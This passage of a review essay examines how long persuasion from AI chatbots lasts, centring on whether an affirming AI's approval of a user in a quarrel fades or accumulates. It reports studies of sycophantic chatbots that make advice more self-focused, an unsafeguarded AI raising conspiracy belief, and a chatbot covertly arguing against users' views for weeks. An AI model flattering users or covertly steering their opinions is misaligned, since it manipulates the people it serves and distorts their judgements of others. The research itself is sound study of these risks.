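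The effects of televised campaign advertising are among the shorter-lived. In January 2006, researchers working with Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas randomly chose when his adverts would start in 18 media markets and how many would run. They surveyed voters daily. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the adverts aired. The effect on opinion in the following week was −0.17 points, or effectively zero. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) calls the effects "strong but short-lived".

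A weekly comparison can't show how quickly an effect disappears within the week. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated this by matching about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the adverts that had aired in each person's area. They estimated that the adverts' effect had a half-life of about four days, compared with one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. The adverts weren't randomly assigned, so other campaign activity could have influenced the estimates, although the researchers adjusted for it where they could.

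The four-day figure also depends on the assumed shape of the decay. The half-life for the presidential adverts was 2 days with a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, and 11 days with constant-rate decay. The data slightly favoured curves that flatten. On any of the curves, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of an advert's effect remained after six weeks.

An effect that lasts a few days can still matter if people act in that time. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with actual votes by county and found that adverts shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those shown in the preceding weeks. Similarly, Paul might message Marta an hour after her chat. If she replies coldly, the fact that she would have softened by the weekend makes little difference to him.

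The effects of written arguments last longer than those of adverts. Coppock ran 18 experiments, most of them repeats of earlier research, in which people read or watched something political, answered questions, and answered them again about ten days later. On average, 44 per cent of the effect remained. If the effect faded at a constant rate, half of it would be gone in a little over eight days, but the results for opinion pieces give reason to doubt that the rate is constant.

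The share of an effect that lasts varies widely around the average. Research reports about whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93 per cent of their effect, while telling people what most economists think about a policy kept 15 per cent.

Doorstep conversations produced the longest-lasting change. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers in Miami visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes. In the treatment group, canvassers asked people to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to use that experience to imagine what life is like for transgender people. In the placebo group, they talked about recycling. The researchers invited the 501 people who came to the door to surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later, and presented the surveys as unrelated to the visit.

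The treatment group was more accepting of transgender people in all four surveys, and initially scored about 10 points higher on a scale of warmth towards them. The researchers took no measurement on the day of the treatment, so we can't calculate how much of the immediate effect survived. Later surveys allow a comparison on one question, support for a law against discrimination. On a scale from −3 to +3, support was 0.36 points higher in the treatment group at six weeks and 0.30 points higher at three months. So 83 per cent of the six-week difference remained at three months, though both estimates are imprecise.

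In the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla also showed everyone an advert attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months, support had recovered from the advert and the gap was still there, so the conversation's effect lasted weeks longer than the advert's among the same people.

This is a reason not to dismiss a chat with an affirming AI as too brief to have lasting effects. But the canvassers asked people to think about someone else's position, while an affirming AI gives Marta a reason not to.

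### What makes a change last

The most widely accepted predictor of how long persuasion lasts is how hard people think about the message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes two leading theories of persuasion that agree on this. People with little time or interest rely on shortcuts, such as whether the source seems credible, and their opinions tend not to last. People who work through the arguments form opinions that last longer. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman, reviewed by Hill and colleagues, strong arguments about urban growth had lost most of their effect 21 days later, except among the few participants who most enjoyed thinking hard.

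People are more willing to think about an issue that affects them. Students pay more attention to a proposed fee increase at their own university than at a distant one. Marta's quarrel affects her, and she spends several rounds of messages describing it. But someone who hears that she did nothing wrong has little left to think about. People wrote longer replies to Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot. If those replies reflect more thought, the effects of criticism from a disapproving AI could last longer than those of praise from an affirming one.

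How long an effect lasts also depends on the kind of message. Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A message can add a new consideration or put more weight on an old one, and he expected the effect of added weight to fade sooner. He sorted his experiments by this theory before analysing how well their effects lasted, although he already knew some of the results for a few of them. Retention averaged 58 per cent where he expected strong persistence, 34 per cent where he expected moderate persistence and 18 per cent where he expected weak persistence. By this reasoning, a chatbot that dwells on how tired Marta was would have a shorter-lived effect than one that gives her a justification she had not thought of.

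Hill and colleagues list early laboratory studies in which researchers made opinion changes last longer by repeating the message, telling people that their peers had found it convincing, or having them write out their reactions. They conclude from these studies that lasting change was hard to produce without such heavy-handed methods. The participants in Study 3 wrote down their impressions of the AI, which might have made its effect last longer too.

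Effects fade faster when someone argues the other side. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman spent $140 million, mostly on summer advertising, against Jerry Brown's $25 million. She led until mid-September, fell behind once Brown began to spend, and lost. That is only one race, but *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests more generally that opinion changes are short-lived where people are likely to meet conflicting information in everyday life. Marta would get that information mainly from Paul, but they aren't speaking.

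The size of an immediate effect is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Coppock found no relationship between size and duration across his experiments. Hill and colleagues estimated that adverts in the 2006 races had about five times the same-day effect of presidential adverts, but the effect of the 2006 adverts faded sooner. So the one-point gap in Study 3 is not evidence that the effect lasts.

Some fading may occur because people at first give the answer they think researchers want. Coppock notes that this pressure may be strongest straight after the treatment. If some participants in Study 3 called themselves right because they thought the researchers wanted that answer, the effect would shrink as that pressure eased, even if their private judgement stayed the same.

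### Persuasion that grows with time

Psychologists call it the sleeper effect when persuasion increases after the message has ended, as it occasionally does. Hovland and his colleagues first noticed it among American soldiers in the Second World War. They compared soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not, and found a larger difference in opinion nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

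The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, meaning a reason to distrust the message, such as an unreliable source. At first the cue cancels the effect of the arguments. Hovland thought that people later forgot the source, but in follow-up experiments they could still name it. He then proposed that they stop connecting the source with the arguments. Pratkanis and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the cue came after the message. They concluded that the cue and the arguments both fade, but the cue fades faster.

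Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. Among people who had received a discounting cue, persuasion rose over time by an average of about *d* = 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. The typical study had 27 people in that condition, far too few to detect an effect that small. The rise was larger when both the arguments and the cue had a strong initial impact, when the cue came after the message, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message.

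Two messages from an experiment by Gruder and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, illustrate the first condition. Each came with a note afterwards saying it was wrong. The note completely cancelled the initial effect of a message favouring a four-day working week, and persuasion later rose by 0.44. A message about turning at traffic lights somewhat persuaded people despite the note (*d* = 0.33), and persuasion did not rise later.

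A rise over time may be a backlash wearing off rather than a sleeper effect. If praise from a chatbot struck Marta as so insincere that she became less sure of herself than people who had never used one, her confidence might later recover as that reaction faded. A comparison with a no-AI control group would help distinguish the two, because a fading backlash would return her confidence to the group's level but not raise it higher.

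Study 3 happened to use the order that favours a sleeper effect. Participants heard the AI's arguments before the researchers explained that they had assigned its stance. If that explanation cancelled the AI's influence and people later forgot the explanation, some of the influence could return. But there may be little to recover, since neither a simple explanation in the experiments by Ross and colleagues nor the AI label in Study 2b cancelled much of the original influence. In Coppock's 18 experiments, no treatment went from having no effect to having a significant one, although he grants that the experiments probably lacked the conditions necessary for a sleeper effect.

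### How fading effects can add up

All of this concerns a single message, but Marta may go back to the chatbot before the effect of the last conversation has gone. If each conversation adds the same amount *b*, and a share *r* of the existing effect survives until the next one, then the effect right after conversation number *n* is

S(n) = r × S(n−1) + b

starting from S(0) = 0. Suppose she has 12 conversations 1.75 days apart, which is roughly the pace of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. With a half-life of 7 days, the share surviving each gap is 0.5^(1.75/7), or 84 per cent. After the second conversation the effect is 0.84 + 1 = 1.84 times that of a single conversation, and after the twelfth it is about 5.5 times. With a half-life of 1.75 days, only half survives each gap, and the total stops growing at about twice the single effect.

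The effects of repeated conversations can therefore add up even as each one fades. The total levels off at b/(1 − r), where b is the effect of one conversation and r is the fraction of it that remains by the next. At that point, each conversation adds only as much as was lost since the previous one. For a 7-day half-life, this limit is about 6.3 times the effect of a single conversation. If one conversation raised perceived rightness by 0.2 points, the total with that half-life would reach 1.1 points by the twelfth conversation.

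The larger effect would still fade once the conversations stopped. Four weeks after the twelfth conversation, the total would have shrunk from 5.5 times the single effect to about a third of that. If effects instead levelled off as they did with the opinion pieces, and half of each never faded, the total after 12 conversations would be at least 6.5 times the single effect, and further conversations would raise it without limit.

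In practice the scale sets a limit, because average perceived rightness in Study 3 was only about 1.8 points below the maximum after the affirming AI. The formula also applies only if every conversation affects the same judgement. If Marta asks about Paul on Monday and about her sister on Wednesday, the second chat may not affect her view of the dinner. But both chats could strengthen a more general belief, such as that she is usually the reasonable one.

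Some evidence from presidential advertising suggests that fading effects can add up. Hill and colleagues calculated what would happen if one candidate's adverts reached the average household twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's once a day. The last week of adverts would have an effect of about 1.9 percentage points, and the previous five weeks a combined effect of about 2.1, because a small part of each advert's effect persisted. In the 2006 races, where effects faded faster, the last week would have an effect of 4.9 points and the previous five almost none.

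The newest message can also outweigh earlier ones. Hill and colleagues report that when Mitchell gave people one new position of an invented candidate each week, their opinion of the candidate depended mostly on that week's position. Likewise, if someone judges each quarrel by their latest chat with an AI, the effects of repeated chats may not add up to much.

### When each conversation has less effect

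In the calculation so far, the twelfth reassurance is as persuasive as the first. Habituation would make *b* shrink. Suppose each conversation adds 20 per cent less than the one before it. The table shows the total right after each conversation, as a multiple of the first conversation's effect.

| Conversation | 7-day half-life | 1.75-day half-life | 7-day half-life, with habituation | 1.75-day half-life, with habituation |
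|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With habituation and a 7-day half-life, the effect peaks at about 2.3 after the fifth conversation and then declines, even though Marta keeps using the chatbot. With the shorter half-life, the effect is smaller after the twelfth conversation than after the first.

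The 20 per cent is an invented figure, and research on repeated persuasion gives little basis for a better one. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded partisan news made opinions more extreme, but by less than the first had. In another experiment, by Lecheler and de Vreese, repetition did not increase the effect.

Baum and colleagues tried to measure how persuasion effects build up, using news articles about legalising marijuana. The effect of one Fox News article was still present two weeks later, so a second article could have added to it. But their estimate of the effect of two articles ranged from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, which is compatible with strong build-up, no build-up or a reversal. They calculated that even if the second article added as much as the first, the simplest adequate experiment would need about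 11,000 people, though fewer would be needed for a treatment with a stronger effect.

Habituation is also easy to confuse with rapid fading because the two can produce similar totals. After six conversations, the total effect is 2.0 with a 1.75-day half-life and no habituation, and 2.2 with a 7-day half-life and habituation. If Marta then stopped using the chatbot for two weeks, less than 0.01 would remain with the shorter half-life and about 0.56 with the longer one.

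## What remains weeks after a single conversation with an AI

Several research teams have surveyed people again weeks or months after one conversation with an AI. Most studied politics or conspiracy theories, and the AI usually gave facts and arguments for an assigned position. Some effects had hardly faded after two months, while others had nearly disappeared after ten.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

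In the best-known early follow-up, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and give the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the theory by responding to that evidence. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, report that more than 2,000 believers took part and that the conversations reduced belief by 20 per cent on average.

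The researchers contacted people again after about ten days and after two months, according to the survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the original difference between the groups was 17 per cent and had not significantly diminished after two months. Some fading could have gone undetected. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that about 1,000 people were followed up at two months, and that Costello thinks the durability still needs replication.

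Conspiracy beliefs may be unusually likely to stay changed, because someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. But Marta's chatbot mostly gives her a more favourable way to see an evening she already knows about.

### Political views after one month and after ten

Changes in political opinion faded more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to AI models about political issues. In the first, GPT-4o moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards its assigned position, compared with a control group. A month later, 36 per cent of the effect remained for one set of conversations and 42 per cent for another.

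The longest follow-up is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and the humans ranged from ordinary online workers to world-champion debaters. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14 per cent of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

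Together, the two projects suggest that fading slows over time. If an effect fell to 39 per cent of its original size in one month and kept shrinking at the same rate, less than a tenth of 1 per cent would be left after ten months. The AI's remaining effect was far larger than that, even at the low end of its confidence interval. But the projects used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

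Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also argue that participants' desire to please researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is reasonable for the part of the effect that lasted, but a much larger part disappeared, and some of that could still have been politeness.

Their last experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and the same choice. The earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

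### Voters before an election

In the Trump and Harris study discussed earlier, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to six-minute conversations with an AI that backed one of the two candidates. Right after the conversations, the groups' preferences differed by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers surveyed people again more than a month later.

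The researchers' main estimate is that about a third of the change remained a month later. They compared each person's change at the follow-up with that person's change right after the conversation. Someone who had moved 10 points further than another participant during the experiment was, on average, still 3.4 points further along at the follow-up. About 16 per cent of participants did not return. When the researchers assumed that these people had fully reverted to their original preferences, the estimate fell from 34 to 25 per cent.

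Retention, as used so far, compares groups, not individuals. By that measure, 26 per cent of the gap in candidate preference remained, but the remaining gap was not reliably different from zero. The original effect was small, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a quarter of it.

Comparing individuals gives more statistical power but weaker evidence. If someone answers carelessly before the conversation and accurately in both later surveys, her answers will show an apparent lasting change that the AI didn't cause. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers to reduce this problem. A study of affirming AI would face the same problem, because people who became surer that they were right might stay surer for reasons unrelated to the AI.

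Lin and colleagues also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects on voting intentions were larger. Canadians whose AI backed Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose AI backed Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the equivalent difference for Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points. The researchers describe a later survey only for the American experiment, so there are no figures for how much of these larger effects remained.

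### Whether honest feedback can undo an effect

A correction could also end an effect early. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects.

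People who had heard the case for the theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which another AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

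In the fourth experiment, people whom an AI had argued out of a theory still believed it less after a corrective conversation, so the corrections didn't just return everyone to their starting point.

This gives some hope that honest feedback could undo the effect of affirmation. If a second chatbot described Paul's evening to Marta and explained what the first had left out, she might end up more willing to apologise than she was at the start. Experiments by Ross and colleagues suggest that only telling her the first chatbot had instructions to agree might do less. Costello and colleagues combined a warning with a detailed rebuttal, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

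The correction also came within minutes. A month after the quarrel, Marta might have told friends her version of events and found new reasons to believe it. The researchers did not survey people again, so we don't know whether the corrected belief lasted.

A further difficulty is that the corrections worked by rebutting false claims, and an affirming AI can mislead without making any. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. An affirming AI can likewise tell Marta that rest is a legitimate need, which is true and leaves a fact-checker nothing to correct. Honest feedback would have to persuade her that Paul's wasted evening mattered more than she had allowed.

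### Advice on personal matters

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on personal matters. In the experiment, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent came back two to three weeks later.

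Weeks after the conversation, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said the same. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of the personal conversations than the headline figure of 75 per cent. Both rates are self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice to seem cooperative.

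People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. This mildly supports studies that rely on repair intention, although both the intention and the action were self-reported.

Effects on well-being were brief. People who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse right after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up weeks later. Most of those who had discussed a personal matter reported acting on the advice during those weeks, so a conversation can have consequences after the feelings it produced have gone.

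The researchers also used an AI to rate how sycophantic each conversation was. The overall rating was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This is only a correlation, and people who invite flattery may also be more willing to take advice. None of the versions of GPT-4o had instructions to take the user's side.

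*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that reflective dialogue with an AI changed how people see themselves. In this study of 400 people, the dialogue raised intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be mistaken, by 0.19 scale points compared with a control group, a standardised effect of about 0.4. The difference was the same two weeks later.

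This result shows that an AI can change people's view of themselves for at least two weeks. But someone who becomes humbler should find it easier to admit a mistake, which is the opposite of what an affirming AI seems to encourage. Humility is also a general trait, so Marta could rate herself as open-minded and still be certain she was right about the dinner.

### The follow-ups compared

The table gives the results of the delayed surveys. Where the researchers compared groups, retention is the share of the original difference that remained.

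| Experiment | Topic | Direction of influence | Immediate effect | Delay | Retention | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | Against people's belief | About 17 points out of 100 | 2 months | No significant decline | About 1,000 of more than 2,000 followed up |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British politics | Towards an assigned position | About 9 points out of 100 | 1 month | 36–42% | – |
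| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policy | Towards an assigned position | 12.9 points out of 100 | 5–10 months | 14% | About 31% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Towards an assigned candidate | About 3 points out of 100 | Over 1 month | 26%, not reliably above zero | 16% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Well-being after personal advice | Lower than after a chat about hobbies | 0.09 on a combined score | 2–3 weeks | None detectable | About 5% |
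| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | Upwards | 0.19 scale points | 2 weeks | About 100% | At most 14% |

The follow-up delays differ too much for the table to show which kinds of effect last longest. An effect that hasn't shrunk after two weeks could still be gone after ten months. Dropout may also inflate the estimates. If everyone who missed the follow-up in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study had gone back to their original opinion, about 10 per cent of the effect would have remained instead of 14.

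### Whether approval would last as long as argument

An affirming AI approves of something people already lean towards. Most of these experiments tested something else, so their figures for how much of an effect lasts may not apply to affirming AI. The 21-day follow-up on political confidence can't show whether affirmation has a lasting effect, because the AI had not strengthened any views.

The American election experiment is partly comparable to a conversation with an affirming AI, because some voters talked to an AI that backed their own candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that this had little effect on their preference, while Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* says it slightly strengthened it. These voters already preferred the candidate, so their preference had less room to change.

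Talking with an AI that backed their candidate made people say they were more likely to vote. Their stated likelihood rose by 2.6 points out of 100 among Trump supporters and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters. It barely changed in either group when the AI backed the other candidate, so the gap between supported and opposed voters came almost entirely from the support. In Study 3, it is unknown how much of the gap came from support and how much from opposition.

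More than a month later, 42 per cent of the gap in voting likelihood remained among Harris supporters and 36 per cent among Trump supporters, though neither figure was reliably different from zero. These estimates do not suggest that encouragement fades faster than opposing arguments, but they are too uncertain to show that it lasts as long. They also concern encouragement to vote, which is different from being told that one treated a friend fairly.

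The amount of factual content could matter too. In the Canadian experiment, an AI arguing for Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points. A chatbot that only reassures Marta may therefore have less effect than one that gives her reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes Landes and colleagues' related finding that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

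But a smaller immediate effect does not necessarily fade faster. The change in intellectual humility came from reflection and lasted two weeks. The changed moral judgements in the small study by Teng and colleagues also lasted two weeks. Both results make it plausible that a chatbot could lastingly change how people judge their own conduct without giving them many new facts.

Someone who discusses a British policy with an AI may not think about it again until the next survey, but Marta will probably see Paul's name on her phone or meet a friend who was at the dinner. Each reminder could lead her to reconsider what she did or to repeat the chatbot's justification.

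If the 1.03-point gap in Study 3 faded at the same rate as the changes in political opinion in the one-month follow-up, about 0.4 points would remain after a month. At the retention rate found after five to ten months, about 0.14 points would remain. These figures only illustrate how large an effect researchers might be looking for.

None of the follow-ups in the table measured how far people thought they had been in the right in a quarrel, whom they blamed or whether they had apologised. Luettgau and colleagues came closest, because many of their participants had discussed a relationship and nearly all returned for the follow-up. But a participant's report of following the AI's advice doesn't show whether they apologised to a friend or stopped speaking to them, since the advice could have been either.

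## What happens over weeks of repeated conversations

If the chatbot's reply made Marta feel better about the dinner, she may go back to it after later quarrels. A small effect could then grow with each conversation, or shrink as reassurance becomes routine. Several trials have followed people through repeated conversations with an AI, over periods of five days to eight weeks. Only one used an AI instructed to affirm people, and none reports how right people thought they had been in a quarrel.

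### Three weeks with an affirming AI

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning, or no AI. People with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the start and end.

For each conversation, people chose a topic from 16 prompts. The researchers wrote these around situations in which someone is considering, or has already done, something that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting sleep. But people also ask chatbots for advice when agreement carries little risk, so whether an AI is affirming or neutral may matter less in everyday use than it did in this study.

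Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the affirming AI and became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral AI (*d* = 0.20).

In the trial, people who used the affirming AI did not grow more certain of their views with each conversation. Each reassurance may have made them more certain by about the same amount, but only about the problem under discussion. Or reassurance may have added no certainty at all, since people who used the neutral AI were about as certain after each session.

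Three shorter studies by the same team suggest why people might become less satisfied with human company. In the first, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation with either a chatbot or someone close to them. They looked mainly to people for emotional support and for recognition of their strengths. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral AI, and the affirming one provided more of both. In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with someone they would normally ask for advice. Those who had used the affirming AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort.

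A single conversation was therefore enough to change what people expected of others. The three-week trial had no group that talked to the affirming AI only once, so we can't tell whether satisfaction would have dropped after one conversation or only after all 12. If Marta came to expect that explaining herself to people is hard work, she might put off writing to Paul even if she thought she owed him an apology. But the third study measured what people expected of advisers, and expecting it to be hard to explain yourself to an adviser is different from avoiding someone you have hurt.

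### What the trial measured about people's view of themselves

Two of the trial's main outcomes, intellectual humility and how far people rated themselves above the average person, are relevant to moral self-assessment. After three weeks, affirmation had no significant effect on either (*d* = 0.01 for humility and 0.06 for self-rating).

With about 340 people in each group, a simple comparison would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.21. The researchers also adjusted for people's first answers, which should have let them detect somewhat smaller effects. So a large change in either trait is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Humility can change in this time, as it did with the reflective dialogues described earlier.

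The self-rating result is harder to reconcile with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with an affirming chatbot made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average. People may have got used to the praise over 12 sessions. The topics could also explain the difference. Rathje and colleagues' participants discussed politics, while describing a refusal to help a friend reminds people of a possible fault, which might offset the praise.

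Both outcomes concern the person in general, so Marta could finish the three weeks with no higher opinion of herself and still have reached the wrong conclusion about each of 12 quarrels. The researchers' analysis of the conversations gives some reason for concern, because the affirming AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs'.

The trial was also a poor test of whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect on a single judgement. With 16 prompts to choose from, people probably discussed different situations, so little of what they concluded about one would have applied to the next. The results may not apply to someone who keeps returning to the same quarrel.

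### Warmth loses its appeal while attachment grows

People can grow tired of a chatbot's manner and still miss it when it is gone. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in a trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. They set the strength by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Users can often talk a chatbot out of following written instructions, but they could not easily undo the steering vector. The researchers also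 randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy.

After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Slightly less than half of this change came from people getting used to the warmth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19 as people came to like them more. People found both about equally helpful throughout. The warmer versions put people in a better mood at first, but this benefit shrank over the month.

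Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, and their ratings rose by about 1.9 points per week, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the study ending. The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

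People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warmer versions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by their affirming AI. The two trials used different models and questions, which might explain the difference. Or claims of friendship might lose their effect sooner than approval does, because approval can be about something new each time.

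A chatbot can be warm without being affirming, for example by telling Marta very warmly that Paul deserves an apology. In practice, though, the two tend to go together. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest, although those settings were somewhat more extreme than the ones in the trial. The warmer versions in the trial therefore probably agreed with people more, so the trial can't separate the effect of agreement from that of friendliness.

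Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the AI was moderately warm. The effect of affirmation could also peak at a moderate level, since extravagant praise might make Marta suspicious, but the three-week trial couldn't test this because it used only one strength of affirmation.

### One conversation compared with twenty

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered further questions about a month later. Together, the two trials seem to show that some effects occur only with repeated sessions.

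| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Warmer minus colder AI, four weeks of conversations | Warmer minus colder AI, a month after one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3, not reliably above zero |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 | +0.9, not reliably above zero |

The researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or cold AI within each trial, but did not randomly assign them to one trial or the other. Although they recruited for both trials from the same pool, people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for a single session.

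The timing differed too. People in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation, while the others answered after a month without any. A single conversation might have raised interest in AI companionship by five points on the day, but most of that increase could have faded before the researchers asked. In that case, the last of the twenty conversations could have produced the whole effect in the longer trial. The figures are therefore consistent with either build-up over repeated conversations or rapid fading after each one.

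In the second trial, whether the AI had been warm or cold in a single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. So Marta's wish to go back to the chatbot may fade if she doesn't act on it, although wanting company from an AI is different from wanting its opinion on a quarrel.

### Familiarity and memory

Using a chatbot may be enough to make people trust it more. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One version of the AI had summaries of the earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had no personal information.

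With all three versions, people felt closer to the AI each day (by about 0.15 points, or *d* = 0.19), found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. Its clearest effect on advice was that people were less receptive to both personalised versions after the first session, though this gap narrowed with time. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise were probably enough to make people less receptive.

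By the end of the week, people were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except those who had used the version with the questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that an AI working from such a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

All of these trends lack a comparison group that used no AI. Answering the same questions every day can itself change people's answers, and the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions. About a tenth of participants dropped out, and they may have liked the AI less. The trial shows that personalisation was not the main reason for the trends, but not that the conversations caused them.

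Memory also matters for interpreting the three-week trial, because Ibrahim and colleagues' AIs started afresh in every session. If Marta complained about her sister, a chatbot with memory could add that Paul had treated her just as unfairly the week before, and so combine separate quarrels into a story in which she is always the reasonable one. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI with memory and found no effect on how much people liked it. The lack of memory in the three-week trial may therefore have made little difference to how people felt about the AI, but its effect on their judgements is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can make models more sycophantic, which is a further reason to think that products with memory could have stronger effects than their trial found.

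### How often the subject comes up

An effect can build up only if people are repeatedly exposed to its cause. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how often that happens. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial product and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began covertly arguing against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

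The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation.

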